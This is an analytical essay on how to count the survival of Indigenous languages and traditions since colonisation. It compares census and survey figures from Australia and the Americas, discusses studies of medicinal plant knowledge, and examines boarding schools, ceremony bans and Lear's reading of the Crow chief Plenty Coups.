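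These languages are hard to count in a census. The Office for the Arts cites an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 speakers for new languages such as these two, far more than the census total. It gives the example of Gurindji Kriol, a mixed language that had emerged by the 1970s. A linguist's survey suggested it had about 1,000 speakers, but only three people reported it in the 2016 census, while 400 reported Gurindji, the traditional language. Some of those 400 may well have meant Gurindji Kriol. Excluding Yumplatok and Kriol, about 62,000 people reported an Indigenous language in 2021, or 7.6% of those counted, and some of them probably spoke other new languages.

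Kriol arguably counts as survival. Aboriginal children learn it from Aboriginal parents, as Patten's test of control over upbringing requires, and outsiders who know only English cannot follow it easily. The government counts new languages towards its target. But Kriol can also replace an older language. According to AIATSIS, by 2005 most of the Jaru of north-western Australia had been shifting to Kriol for 20 to 30 years. A Jaru child who speaks only Kriol still speaks an Aboriginal language, but cannot understand a story her great-grandmother told in Jaru.

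A survival rate that starts in 1788 should leave Kriol out of both the numerator and the denominator, because Kriol was not on the list at contact. The researcher should grade Jaru on its own speakers. The growth of Kriol does not by itself prove that an older language is in decline, since many people speak both. The Office for the Arts considers it unclear whether new languages affect the use of traditional ones at all. Marmion and colleagues asked 288 Indigenous people about the new languages and found that they disagreed. In a count of peoples, Kriol should have its own column, because a people that has moved from Jaru to Kriol is in a different position from one that has moved to English.

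Mixed languages make it harder to decide which languages count as strong. In the Warlpiri community of Lajamanu, researchers found in 2005 that children understood Warlpiri and could speak it when they had to, but mostly chose a mixed form, Light Warlpiri. The third survey still listed Warlpiri as strong. Tiwi, from islands north of Darwin, had about 2,000 speakers in the 2016 census, but the institute did not class it as strong because the modern language has changed rapidly and radically from the traditional one.

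The surveys' definitions could support either view of Tiwi. A traditional language includes any variety directly descended from one spoken before colonisation, while a new language formed through contact after 1788. If the question is whether the Tiwi survived as a people, it seems fairer to count modern Tiwi as a changed form of their traditional language. That would raise the number of strong traditional languages in the third survey from 12 to 13, and the strictest survival rate from 4.8% to 5.2%.

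## The count in the Americas

The Americas have no single estimate like the one most researchers accept for Australia, 250 languages in 1788. Linguists have counted the languages of the north, the middle and the south separately, by different methods, and the results are hard to combine.

### How many languages there were

Michael Krauss estimated that about 300 languages were spoken in what are now the United States and Canada when Europeans arrived. Ives Goddard, who edited the language volume of the Smithsonian's *Handbook of North American Indians* (1996), put the number at perhaps 400. Their estimates differ partly because some peoples died out or scattered before anyone wrote down more than a few of their words. Woodbury cites a survey that lists 194 surviving languages, or 49% to 65% of the original number. Both adults and children spoke 33 of these, or 8% to 11% of the original number.

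Estimates of language survival in Mexico depend heavily on the list used. In 1864 the historian Manuel Orozco y Berra named 182 languages and dialects and considered 62 of them lost. The Mexican government's 2008 catalogue lists 68 languages, divided into 364 varieties. Dividing these two figures by Orozco y Berra's 182 gives survival rates of 37% and 200%. Neither rate is meaningful, because he mixed languages with dialects and the catalogue separates them. The early records for Central America are even sparser.

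Čestmír Loukotka's *Classification of South American Indian Languages* (1968) has the longest list for South America, with almost 1,500 names of living and dead languages. Many of the dead languages are known only by name, and some of the names probably refer to the same language. The linguist Lyle Campbell has estimated that about 420 South American languages are still spoken.

The linguist Aryon Rodrigues estimated in 1993 that Brazil alone had about 1,200 languages in 1500, extrapolating from the few areas with good early records. Linguists who count mutually intelligible varieties as one language usually put the number in Brazil today at 150 to 180. Rodrigues's total is hard to reconcile with Loukotka's. Together they imply that the rest of South America had only 300 languages to begin with. It still has at least 240, so Argentina, Colombia and their neighbours would have lost implausibly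 few. The totals probably differ because Rodrigues allowed for languages that nobody had recorded, while Loukotka could list only those that had left some trace.

| Region | At contact | Still spoken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North of Mexico | 300–400 | 194 (around 2000) | 49–65% |
| Mexico | 182 names, some of them dialects | 68 languages or 364 varieties | No valid rate |
| South America | About 1,500 | About 420 | 28% |
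| Brazil alone | About 1,200 | 150–180 | 13–15% |

Applying Rodrigues's method to the Mississippi valley would add lost languages there too and lower the northern survival rate. The table therefore does not show that languages in Brazil fared four times worse than those further north.

### Five Brazilian series

Brazil's last two censuses asked everyone who identified as Indigenous which people they belonged to and whether they spoke an Indigenous language at home. In *2022 Census*, a news release from the national statistics agency, IBGE, Peters and Loschi (2025) report that four of five measures rose between the two censuses and one fell.

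| | 2010 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous population | 896,917 | 1,694,836 | +89% |
| Ethnic groups | 305 | 391 | +28% |
| Indigenous languages | 274 | 295 | +8% |
| Speakers aged five and over | 293,853 | 433,980 | +48% |
| Share of people aged five and over who speak one | 37.35% | 28.51% | −8.84 points |

As in Australia, the share fell because the population grew faster than the number of speakers. Dividing the number of speakers by their share of the population gives about 787,000 Indigenous people aged five and over in 2010 and 1.52 million in 2022, an increase of 93%. The number of speakers grew by about half over the same period, and their share fell from 37% to about 28.5%.

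Most of the additional people live outside Indigenous Lands, the areas the Brazilian state has set aside for Indigenous peoples. Tokarnia (2025) reports in *Number of Brazil’s indigenous language speakers rise 50% in 12 years* that the share of speakers rose from 57.35% to 63.22% on these lands and fell from 12.67% to 9.78% elsewhere. She describes the second pair as shares of all Indigenous people, but the arithmetic works only if they are shares of those living outside the lands. On that reading, the outside population aged five and over grew from about 352,000 to 989,000, rising from 45% to 65% of the total.

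The national share fell only because the group with few speakers nearly tripled in size. If the two groups had kept their 2010 proportions, the 2022 rates would have produced a national share of about 39%, slightly higher than in 2010.

Outside the lands, the number of speakers more than doubled, from 44,590 to 96,685, but speakers made up only 8% of the net increase of about 637,000 people. These totals cannot show whether families in the cities stopped passing on their languages over the same years, though some may well have.

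### What better counting added

The Brazilian census uses two questions to identify Indigenous people. Everyone answers the first, about colour or race, which includes "Indigenous" as an option. In certain places, anyone who chooses another option is then asked whether they consider themselves Indigenous. According to IBGE's *Censo Demográfico 2022* (2025), the full report on peoples and languages, the second question originated in a 2008 pilot census, when the chief of an Indigenous Land did not identify as Indigenous on the first.

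In 2010 interviewers asked the second question only on Indigenous Lands, and it added 78,954 people to the Indigenous count. In 2022 they also asked it in other places where the agency knew or suspected that Indigenous people lived. They asked 18.7 million people, and 467,194 said yes. The difference between the two totals, about 388,000, is 49% of the increase in the Indigenous population between 2010 and 2022.

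The other half is harder to explain. By the colour question alone, the population rose from about 818,000 to 1.23 million, or 3.4% a year for twelve years, which births alone are unlikely to explain. Part of the increase must come from people who had previously given another answer or whom interviewers had missed. The census recorded an even larger increase earlier, from 294,132 Indigenous people in 1991 to 734,128 in 2000, and demographers could not account for it by births and deaths. In 1960, enumerators had orders to record people as Indian only if they lived in Indigenous villages or government posts, and to record everyone else who claimed to be Indian as "brown". Long-term changes in the share of Indigenous people who speak an Indigenous language would therefore mostly reflect changes in who else was counted as Indigenous.

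Changes in method could explain the whole rise in the number of languages. The 2010 total covers people aged five and over, while the 2022 total covers those aged two and over. In 2022 each person could name three languages instead of two, though only 997 people named a third. The agency also consulted government bodies, researchers and Indigenous representatives to expand its list of names, and a language needed only one speaker to count. One of its sources was a linguist's table that distinguishes between languages as linguists classify them and the names communities use for their own languages. That distinction helps explain why the census counts 295 languages in Brazil while linguists count 150 to 180. Dividing 295 by Rodrigues's 1,200 would give 25%, but this calculation has the same fault as dividing Australia's 177 languages by 250.

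The count of peoples has similar problems. People reported 75 groups in 2022 that nobody had reported in 2010. The agency also split some larger groups and changed how it counted peoples from other American countries. In 2010 it put these peoples in one category, but in 2022 it listed each one separately if it had more than 20 members in Brazil. Some of these peoples are recent arrivals from Venezuela. Twenty-one of the 391 groups on the 2022 list have fewer than 15 people. None of this makes the new groups less real, but the increase of 86 groups since 2010 does not mean that 86 more peoples survived colonisation.

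The increase in speakers is the most interesting of the four changes, and the least settled. Both figures cover people aged five and over, so the change in the age limit did not affect it. On Indigenous Lands, the number of speakers rose by about 88,000 while the population rose by only 99,000. Children learning from their parents must be part of the reason. But the agency recognised 573 lands in 2022, up from 505, so some speakers were newly counted in this category even though they had not moved. Interviewers also reached more remote places. To count the Yanomami, who live in the mountains on the Venezuelan border and often move their villages, they located houses with daily satellite images and travelled there in police helicopters. Counting such peoples more completely raises the share of Indigenous people who speak an Indigenous language, because many of their members speak one, while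 counting more city-dwellers lowers it.

Peters and Loschi quote Fernando Damasco, an IBGE manager, who credits revival programmes and bilingual education with some of the growth in speakers. He also says that Portuguese is spreading within Indigenous Lands, but this fits the figures less well, since the share of people there who speak no Portuguese rose from 28.85% to 30.96%. The national share fell from 17.49% to 11.93%, again because of the many additional people outside the lands. The best sign for the languages is that those who speak only an Indigenous language are mostly young. They are learning their own language first, and most will learn Portuguese later, at school or at work.

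The census provides little information about fluency. It records the languages people use at home, so it can miss a woman who speaks Tikúna only when she visits her sister. It also counts Nheengatu, the Indigenous language with the most speakers in Brazil's cities, like any other Indigenous language. Nheengatu grew out of a coastal language that missionaries and traders carried up the Amazon, where some peoples adopted it in place of their own. Anyone calculating a survival rate from 1500 should treat Nheengatu with the same care as Kriol in Australia.

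### Fewer speakers and more Native Americans

In the United States, both the number and the share of speakers are falling. USAFacts' *How many people … speak a language other than English at home?*, which republishes government survey data, gives 139,312 Navajo speakers in 2025. Wild (2026), in *161,000 People Speak Native Languages at Home, New Data Shows*, reports 161,000 speakers of all other Native languages, down 18.1% since 2010.

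Wild also reports that Navajo lost 19% of its speakers, but dates the fall to "2010-2015", which cannot be right. The U.S. Census Bureau's *In Some States, Native North American Languages Were Among the Most Spoken* (2025) gives 166,826 Navajo speakers for 2009–2013 and 161,174 for 2017–2021, a drop of only 3%. A 19% fall to 139,000 implies a starting figure of about 172,000, close to the nearly 170,000 that Language Magazine reported for 2006–2010. The period must therefore be 2010 to 2025.

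The total number of speakers of all Native languages was about 372,000 in 2006–2010, 364,000 in 2009–2013 and 342,000 in 2017–2021, and it is about 300,000 now. The decline seems to have sped up, but some of the change may be due to chance because the last figure comes from a single year of a sample survey and the others from five years each. The bureau also changed its language codes in 2016. Of the 29 languages with separate figures for both 2009–2013 and 2017–2021, ten lost speakers, including Zuni and Choctaw, three gained speakers, and 16, including Cherokee and Hopi, showed no clear change.

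When a people is growing, the number who speak its language can hold steady while the share who speak it falls. According to the Navajo Times, 93% of Navajos spoke the language in 1980, 84% in 1990 and 76% in 2000. The Navajo Nation had about 400,000 enrolled citizens in 2021, so 139,000 speakers would be roughly 35% of them. The comparison is loose because the survey leaves out children under five and enrolled citizens who know Navajo but do not use it at home. Still, no plausible correction would raise the share to its 2000 level.

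The survey question explains part of the difference between how many people are counted as speaking a language and how many know it. *Native North American Languages Spoken at Home in the United States* (Siebens and Julian 2011) describes the form as asking whether a person speaks a language other than English *at home*. An elder who lives with English-speaking grandchildren may truthfully answer no, and so may most people who are learning a language such as Myaamia (the Miami people's name for their language) in classes and at camps.

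A sample survey also misses small languages. The bureau reports just over 70 Native languages, while *The State of Languages in the U.S.*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, counts 169 that UNESCO lists as vulnerable or endangered, so a count based on the survey would miss more than half of the surviving languages.

Meanwhile, the number of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, rose from 5.2 million in the 2010 census to 9.7 million in 2020, according to Indian Country Today. Part of the increase came from changes to the census questions and to how the bureau coded the answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *A Look at the Largest American Indian and Alaska Native Tribes* (2023) reports that the number who gave American Indian as their only race rose by 11.6%, while the number who gave it alone or in combination nearly doubled.

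The bureau's annual estimates have since become even harder to use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *National Native American Heritage Month* (2025) put the population at 7.7 million in 2024. A year later the figure was 13.95 million, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Marks Native American Heritage Month With New Population Figures* (2026). An increase of six million in one year is too large to be real growth. It probably happened because the bureau switched to a new base file for its estimates, a change reported by Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. If there are 300,000 speakers, they make up 3.9% of the population on the older estimate and 2.2% on the newer one.

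Quintero (2026), in *Former President Nez warns Trump census proposal could weaken Native representation*, reports on a proposal to drop the race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census, which could eliminate the denominator.

Some published percentages of Native-language speakers are based on populations that include non-Native people. Language Magazine reports that 5.4% of residents of American Indian and Alaska Native areas speak a Native language at home. The 237,000 speakers in those areas imply a total population of about 4.4 million, which includes many non-Native residents, particularly in Oklahoma. The percentage therefore can't show how common it is for members of a particular people, such as the Choctaw, to speak their own language.

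### Second-language speakers in Canada

Canada's census records whether people can hold a conversation in an Indigenous language and what language they first learned at home, so it can distinguish people who grew up with a language from those who learned it later. In 2021, 237,420 Indigenous people, about 13% of the Indigenous population, could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. This number was 4.3% lower than in 2016, the first fall since comparable figures began in 1991.

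The number of people with an Indigenous language as their mother tongue fell by about 8%, to roughly 172,000. Second-language speakers increased by about 7%, to 66,000, and now make up 28% of the total. Older speakers are dying faster than children are growing up with the languages, and new learners replace fewer than a third of the mother-tongue speakers lost.

How to count the learners depends on the measure. A strict test of transmission would exclude them, because they did not learn the language at home as small children. That seems too harsh on a mother who learned Cree at university and now speaks it to her baby. The baby will count as a first-language speaker in a later census, but only if the mother keeps speaking Cree at home.

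Canada's question also makes its figures look better than those of the United States. Many second-language speakers use the language mainly in class or at ceremonies, so they would answer no to the American question about speaking it at home.

### Nahuatl, Maya and Quechua

Some Indigenous languages in Mexico and the Andes each have more speakers than all the Indigenous languages of the United States and Canada combined. Mexico's 2020 census found 7.4 million people aged three and over who spoke an Indigenous language, up from 6.9 million in 2010. Nahuatl had 1.65 million speakers and Maya, the language of the Yucatán peninsula, had 775,000. The wider Mayan family, which includes the large languages of Guatemala, has several million speakers.

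The 7.4 million were 6.1% of Mexicans in that age group, compared with 6.6% in 2010 and about 16% of those aged five and over in 1930. These percentages also reflect the growth of the Spanish-speaking population, so the totals for single languages are more informative. Nahuatl gained about 65,000 speakers in the decade, while Maya lost about 20,000 even though the peninsula's population was growing quickly. That loss is hard to explain unless many children of Maya speakers were growing up without the language.

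Quechua is the largest Indigenous language family in the Andes. Speakers from Cusco and from the central highlands of Peru often cannot understand one another, and Ethnologue lists more than 40 Quechua languages. Peru's censuses count Quechua as one language. The number of people with Quechua as their first language rose from 3.2 million in 1993 to 3.4 million in 2007 and 3.8 million in 2017. Their share of the population fell from about 16.5% to 13%, then rose to 13.6%.

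That small rise can only come from more children learning Quechua at home or from people reporting a language they used to conceal, because an adult cannot acquire a new first language. The second explanation is plausible, since Peruvians have long looked down on Quechua but attitudes have improved. The question also doesn't show whether people still use Quechua, so the total would include a man in Lima who spoke it until he was six and has spoken Spanish to his own children.

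### Settlement, numbers and schooling

The national shares differ enormously, though no two countries ask the same question.

| Country | Speakers | People who identify as Indigenous | Share | What the census or survey asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2020 | 7.1 million | 23.2 million | 31% | Speaks an Indigenous language |
| Brazil, 2022 | 434,000 | 1.52 million | 28.5% | Speaks one at home |
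| Canada, 2021 | 237,000 | 1.81 million | 13% | Can hold a conversation in one |
| United States, 2025 | 300,000 | 7.7–13.95 million | 2–4% | Speaks one at home |

Mexico's row leaves out speakers who do not identify as Indigenous. They are a small minority of speakers there, but most Guaraní speakers in Paraguay are not Indigenous.

The date of settlement does not explain the order of the countries. Spain conquered central Mexico in the 1520s, almost a century before the first lasting English colonies, yet Mexico has the highest share. Within Brazil the date seems to matter more. The Portuguese settled the north-eastern coast first, and linguists usually name the Fulni-ô as the only people in that region, outside Maranhão, who still use their own language every day. Bahia, a state on that coast, has members of 233 Indigenous peoples, but Amazonas has the most speakers, 137,421. Amazonas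 is deep in the interior, where settlers came later and in smaller numbers. Distance, forest and disease varied along with the date, so these figures cannot separate their effects.

The number of speakers a language had at contact looks more important. Nahuatl and Quechua were the languages of empires with millions of subjects, and Spanish priests and officials found it useful to learn them. Bromham and colleagues likewise found that a small number of speakers was the strongest predictor of endangerment worldwide. But having many speakers does not protect a language much once families change what they speak at home. Navajo has far more speakers than any other Native language in the United States, yet since 2010 its number of speakers has fallen at about the same rate as the total for all the others.

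Bromham and colleagues also found more endangerment where people spend more years at school. The table is consistent with this, since adults in the United States and Canada have had several more years of schooling than those in Mexico or Brazil. But four countries are too few for a test, and the United States and Canada are also richer, and their settlers came to outnumber Indigenous people much more heavily. Damasco links the age at which young Indigenous Brazilians add Portuguese to their own language with starting school and work, but people can add a language without giving up their first. Among Indigenous Brazilians aged 15 and over, about 15% of those who speak both an Indigenous language and Portuguese at home cannot read and write, compared with 13% of those who speak only Portuguese.

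## Counting traditions other than language

Linguists can list most of a region's languages and grade the vitality of each, as Ethnologue does, but traditions have no comparable catalogue. Nobody has listed a whole continent's rituals, marriage rules and hunting customs at contact, and researchers haven't agreed on where one tradition ends and another begins. A count of traditions therefore has to rely on indicators that researchers can observe or ask about and that usually accompany a living tradition.

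For a ceremony, researchers can record when a people last held it and how many people know enough to lead it. The number of leaders is a better indicator of whether the ceremony will continue. If an initiation needs singers from three clans and the last singer in one of them dies, the ceremony may stop even though hundreds of people want to continue it.

Many censuses ask about religion, but their figures can leave out people who combine traditional practices with another faith. Fewer than 2% of Indigenous Australians name a traditional religion on the census form, which allows only one answer, so a Lutheran whose sons go through initiation is counted only as a Lutheran.

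Researchers can check whether people follow a marriage rule by counting the marriages that fit it. The Warlpiri, for example, divide themselves into eight named groups, often called skins. A child's skin depends on the parents' skins and determines whom the child should marry. Even where few marriages follow this rule, people may still use skins to decide who owes help to whom.

Researchers measure land use by counting the people who hunt, gather or burn the land, and ecological knowledge by testing whether people can name a plant and say what it is for. Surveys are cheaper but less precise. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Social Survey* (2016), a guide to the 2014–15 survey, lists fishing among the cultural activities that interviewers asked about. A man who fishes from a city pier and a woman who spears fish by her grandfather's rules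 would both have answered yes, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a person fishes in a traditional way.

### Clan and homeland in Australia

Two survey questions come closest to asking Indigenous Australians whether they still belong to a particular people. One is whether they identify with a clan, tribal or language group. The other is whether they recognise an area as their homelands or traditional country.

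| Adults | Identify with a group | Recognise homelands |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | 72% |
| 2012–13 | 63% | 73% |
| 2014–15 | 62% | 76% |
| 2018–19 | – | 74% |
| 2022–23 | about 66% | 76% |

Most of the homelands figures come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Sense of belonging* (2025), and the 2012–13 row comes from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *The Indigenous population key points*. The 62% comes from the Bureau's *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Social Survey, 2014-15*, which also found that only 11% of Indigenous people mainly spoke an Indigenous language at home. So many people who have lost their language can still name the group or country they belong to.

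The possible answers to the question about groups included "a mission", a settlement, usually run by a church, where people from several groups often lived together. Someone who identifies only with a mission therefore counts towards the 62%, although no mission existed in 1788. Including such people is a mistake if the aim is to follow the peoples of 1788, but reasonable if the aim is to find people who regard themselves as one group.

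Recognising a homeland is also more common than living on it. In 2022–23, according to the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Performance Framework's *Key messages*, 22% of adults lived on their homelands and another 52% lived elsewhere but could visit. Of those who could visit, 63% visited less than once a year or never. Half of adults in very remote areas lived on their homelands, compared with a tenth in major cities. Identification with a group varied less, from 79% in the Northern Territory to 43% in Tasmania.

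Young Indigenous Australians are less likely than older ones to recognise a homeland. The National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Indigenous people with access to their traditional lands* (2017) gives 63% for those aged 15 to 24 and 85% for those aged 45 to 54. But the national share rose slightly over twenty years, when it should have fallen as older people died if each generation were losing the connection. Many people therefore probably learn where their country is, or start to care about it, as they get older. The Bureau drew the series from two different surveys, though, which could hide a small decline.

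The time children spend with people who can teach them is a better guide to a tradition's future. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Culture key for Aboriginal and Torres Strait children* reports that 28% of children aged 3 to 14 spent at least a day a week with community leaders or Elders in 2014–15. The share was 50% in remote areas and 23% elsewhere. This is the closest the surveys come to measuring transmission, although they do not record what the children learned.

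Language and other traditions tend to go together. The Office for the Arts cites an analysis of the same survey in which people whose main language was Indigenous were 31 percentage points more likely to hunt, fish or gather than people who spoke only English. Those who spoke just some of an Indigenous language were 15 points more likely. Part of the gap must come from where people live, since remote communities have more speakers and more places to hunt.

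Indigenous researchers and communities have also designed their own indicators. *Developing Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultural indicators* describes Mayi Kuwayu, a long-term study of cultural practice and expression, family support and health. The researchers mailed the questionnaire to more than 200,000 people in 2018 and have over 11,000 participants. People who care about their culture were probably more likely to reply, so the study is less suited to estimating how many people keep a tradition than to its main purpose, which is to test whether culture and wellbeing are related.

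### Medicinal plants known in one language

The best-known attempt to link a tradition to languages is a 2021 study of medicinal plant knowledge by the ecologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte. According to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*, their data covered 3,597 plant species with 12,495 medicinal uses, recorded among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75% of the uses appeared in only one language. Threatened languages accounted for over 86% of this unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia and 31% in New Guinea, while fewer than 5% of the plant species were threatened. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte concluded that losing languages would harm medicinal knowledge more than losing plants would.

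The researchers defined a use as a plant paired with one of 20 broad categories, such as the digestive system or dental health. If one people takes a bark for diarrhoea and another takes it for stomach worms, both uses fall under digestion and count as shared. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *A neglected threat to ethnobotany*, the researchers therefore consider 75% a conservative estimate of the uses that are not shared.

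Gaps in the records push the figure the other way. Kik, Adamec and colleagues (2021), in *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, note that the literature contains plant uses for only 20% of that country's language groups, and more than 100 uses for just 2.5%. If five neighbouring peoples treat fever with the same leaf but a botanist has visited only one of them, the leaf will look like knowledge unique to one language. A good deal of the knowledge that researchers have recorded in only one language may therefore exist in others too.

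Even knowledge unique to one people can survive the loss of their language. Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, estimate that the loss of threatened languages could shrink recorded knowledge of Amazonian plants by 26%. They acknowledge that this assumes the worst case, in which all the knowledge disappears with the language. They also argue that 26% may be too low, because half of Amazonia's Indigenous groups are missing from the literature. But their sources go back to 1504 and do not distinguish current uses from those abandoned long ago, so some of the knowledge counted as at risk may already be gone.

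Kik and colleagues tested 6,190 secondary-school students in Papua New Guinea who between them spoke 392 languages. Students who knew their language better also knew more birds and more traditional plant uses, though this is partly because the test asked for names. But when students could not name a plant in their own language and answered in English or Tok Pisin, the country's main common language, 80% of the uses they gave were medicinal. Most of those involved the same ten species, such as papaya, citrus and aloe vera, only two of which were native. Uses in sorcery, ceremonies and house building were much more common among the answers in Indigenous languages.

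A people can also lose traditional knowledge while still speaking its language. *When minority language persistence is not enough* (2026) reports on valleys in the Italian Alps where people still speak Cimbrian, Mòcheno and Ladin, and where some schools teach the local words for nature. In the Mòcheno community, the number of plants in use has fallen by 65% since the 1980s. In *Patterns in the transmission of traditional ecological knowledge*, Si (2020) tested speakers of Kune, a language in northern Australia that small children are still learning. Age was only weakly linked to the ability to name plants, and not linked to the ability to name birds. The linguist Wilmar D'Angelis told Pesquisa FAPESP that some Brazilian peoples have kept much ancestral knowledge after giving up their language, because they continued the practices. Researchers therefore have to test for plant knowledge directly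 and cannot infer it from whether the language is still spoken.

### How governments broke the chain

Governments that set out to end a people's traditions usually began with its children. In the United States, agents recruited or seized Native American children for boarding schools, sometimes by withholding rations from parents who refused. The schools cut the children's hair, took their clothes, gave them new names, and filled much of the day with farm work, laundry and prayer. In an article republished by Giving Compass, a researcher who studied more than 700 former pupils singled out five practices: starting school at seven or younger, rare or no family visits, forced church attendance, punishment for speaking the language, and a ban on traditions.

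The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (2022) confirmed that the government pursued assimilation through the schools while also taking Indian land. The two policies supported each other, since officials expected that children trained to farm small family plots would need far less land than their parents.

The numbers are incomplete. The Interior Department, which runs the Bureau, identified 417 federal schools and at least 973 children who died at them, but could name only about 18,600 pupils. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that at least 150,000 children attended residential schools. In Australia, *Bringing Them Home* estimated that officials removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from their families between 1910 and 1970.

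In the 2022–23 Australian health survey, 13% of Indigenous adults said they had themselves been taken from their families. Most of them are too young for the policies that ended around 1970, so the figure must include many later removals by child-protection services. Of the people who recognise a homeland, 48% had relatives who were removed, compared with 31% of those who don't. This is probably because people who know their family's history know both where it came from and who was taken, while some descendants of removed children know neither. The difference is not good evidence that removal strengthens ties to country.

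Feir (2016), for Canada, and Gregg (2018), for the United States, found that the schools reduced later use of Indigenous languages or participation in traditional activities, but raised education and income in the long term. Such studies can only cover pupils who survived, and higher income does not show that teaching pupils the same things required punishing them for speaking Cree.

The effect on identity was less uniform. The Heard Museum's *Choices and Legacies* records that some pupils felt the schools had strengthened their "Indianness". Children from many peoples met there and found they had enemies and jokes in common. Helen Sekaquaptewa, who returned to the Hopi mesas from Phoenix in 1918, remembered her mother promising not to press her to change her ways or her clothes if she would stay. A survey question about Indian identity would not capture this distance between mother and daughter.

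A second set of laws targeted adults. Canada banned the potlatch from 1885 to 1951. At a potlatch, families on the Pacific coast feast their guests and give them gifts. Guests who accept the gifts become witnesses to the host's claim to a name, a marriage or an inheritance, so the ban interfered with kinship and property as well as ritual. After a large potlatch on Village Island in 1921, about twenty people went to prison and an official confiscated the masks and coppers. Some families kept holding potlatches in secret, or delivered the gifts from house to house at Christmas so that they looked like Christmas presents.

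The United States banned the Sun Dance and other ceremonies from 1883 to 1934, enforcing the ban through Courts of Indian Offenses. The ban lasted long enough that everyone who had led a ceremony as an adult before 1883 could have died by the time it ended.

### "After this nothing happened"

Potlatches held despite the ban were still potlatches. The hosts knew what they were doing, and some went to prison for it. By contrast, the philosopher Jonathan Lear thought the Crow had lost something that defiance could not have saved.

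*Radical Hope* (Lear, 2006) starts from a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. Near the end of his life, Plenty Coups told his story to Frank Linderman, a white writer, but would not talk about the years after the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved to a reservation. He explained that his people's hearts had fallen to the ground and "after this nothing happened." Taken literally, this is false, as noted in an essay on Lear in *The Point*, since Plenty Coups married, settled on the reservation and testified several times before Congress.

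Lear uses the practice of counting coups to explain how it could be true. A Crow warrior earned honour by specific deeds, such as striking an enemy fighter with a special stick, taking a weapon from a living enemy, or stealing a horse tethered inside an enemy camp. These deeds made sense because the Crow were fighting the Sioux and others for their existence. They helped settle who was brave, and so who was worth following or marrying. Preparing a meal or raising a son could be part of getting ready for war.

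On the reservation, the government outlawed war between tribes, and taking a Sioux horse became theft. A young man could still ride off and take one, but he would not have counted a coup, because the enemies, the danger and the shared purpose that made the act a coup were gone. Young Crow still spoke of counting coup, mostly as a symbol. Lear suggests that when Plenty Coups said that nothing happened, he may have meant that nothing could any longer count as an event in a Crow life. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who raised children on the reservation, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

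Lear uses "radical hope" to mean hope for "coming back to life in a form that is not yet intelligible," a phrase that Metapsychology's *Radical Hope* quotes. An ordinary hope has a definite object, such as the return of the buffalo. Plenty Coups could not say what a good Crow life would be once the old one had ended, but he trusted that there would be one. He drew this trust from a boyhood dream in which a storm flattened a forest and left one tree standing, the home of the chickadee, a bird that listens and learns from others. He took the dream as advice to work with the whites and learn from them, and The Point credits this policy with sparing the Crow some of what happened to other tribes.

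The evidence for all this is thin, since it consists of one remark that Linderman heard through interpreters and recorded in a note. Plenty Coups may have been grieving, or may have thought the later years were none of a white man's business. Lear knows this, and asks only what the words could have meant.

The more serious problem is that readers have drawn a more sweeping conclusion from the book than Crow history supports. Charles Taylor, reviewing it in The New York Review of Books, wrote that many Crow survive "but their culture is gone." Yet most Crow children still learned Crow as their first language in the 1960s, thirty years after Plenty Coups died, and people kept their clans and the duties that go with them. Frederick Hoxie's *Parading Through History* (1995) describes the reservation decades as a time when the Crow built new political institutions and became a nation in a more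 organised sense than before. Measured by language, and perhaps by self-government too, much of Crow culture survived.

Crow elders still judged war deeds by the tradition of counting coups after the Second World War. Joe Medicine Crow, a Crow soldier in the US Army, had disarmed a German in hand-to-hand combat, led a war party and run off about fifty horses that belonged to SS officers. When he came home and told the elders, they recognised that he had done everything required of a war chief. Their ability to apply the old standard to a new case is hard to explain if it had become unintelligible. Lear could fairly answer that one man's exploits in somebody else's war did not restore a society organised around such deeds.

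### Old contents, new forms

The families who gave potlatch gifts at Christmas changed the form of a practice but kept its purpose. The Crow Sun Dance kept its English name but lost its original purpose, which was revenge. A Crow mourner used to dance it to gain a vision that would help him avenge a relative killed by enemies. The Crow had stopped holding it by about 1875. In 1941 William Big Day introduced a version he had learned from the Shoshone of Wyoming, and dancers have since prayed in it for health and for their families.

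The Native American Church, which combines Christian elements with the ceremonial use of peyote, a cactus, is harder to classify. It is an Indigenous religion with Indigenous leaders, but peyote was new to most Plains peoples in the late nineteenth century. A count of traditions should list the church separately, as a count of languages should list Kriol.

A name can also remain in use after the practice behind it has ended, even without a ban or a conquest. Settlers from north-western Italy moved to the mountains of Basilicata, in the south, between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries. In *Nine Centuries, Seven Words*, De Canio, Nepote and colleagues (2026) found seven plant names there that are not found in the surrounding dialects. Several of these names are for plants that nobody gathers any more.

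### Continued, changed or ended

A researcher can score each tradition by asking whether people still practise it, whether younger members are learning it from older ones, and whether earlier practitioners would have recognised its purpose. If all three answers are yes, the tradition has continued. If people practise and teach it for a different purpose, it has changed. If nobody practises it, or only the name is left, it has ended. If people practise it but no longer teach it, the researcher should keep its score for now and record the age of its youngest practitioner, as for a language that only grandparents speak.

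| Tradition | Practised | Taught | Earlier purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potlatch | Yes | Yes | Largely | Continued |
| Crow Sun Dance | Yes | Yes | No | Changed |
| Counting coups against neighbouring peoples | No | No | – | Ended |

The researcher should note interruptions separately, because the score does not show that the Crow went more than sixty years without a Sun Dance. Anyone who wants to apply Patten's test should also note outside control over teaching separately.

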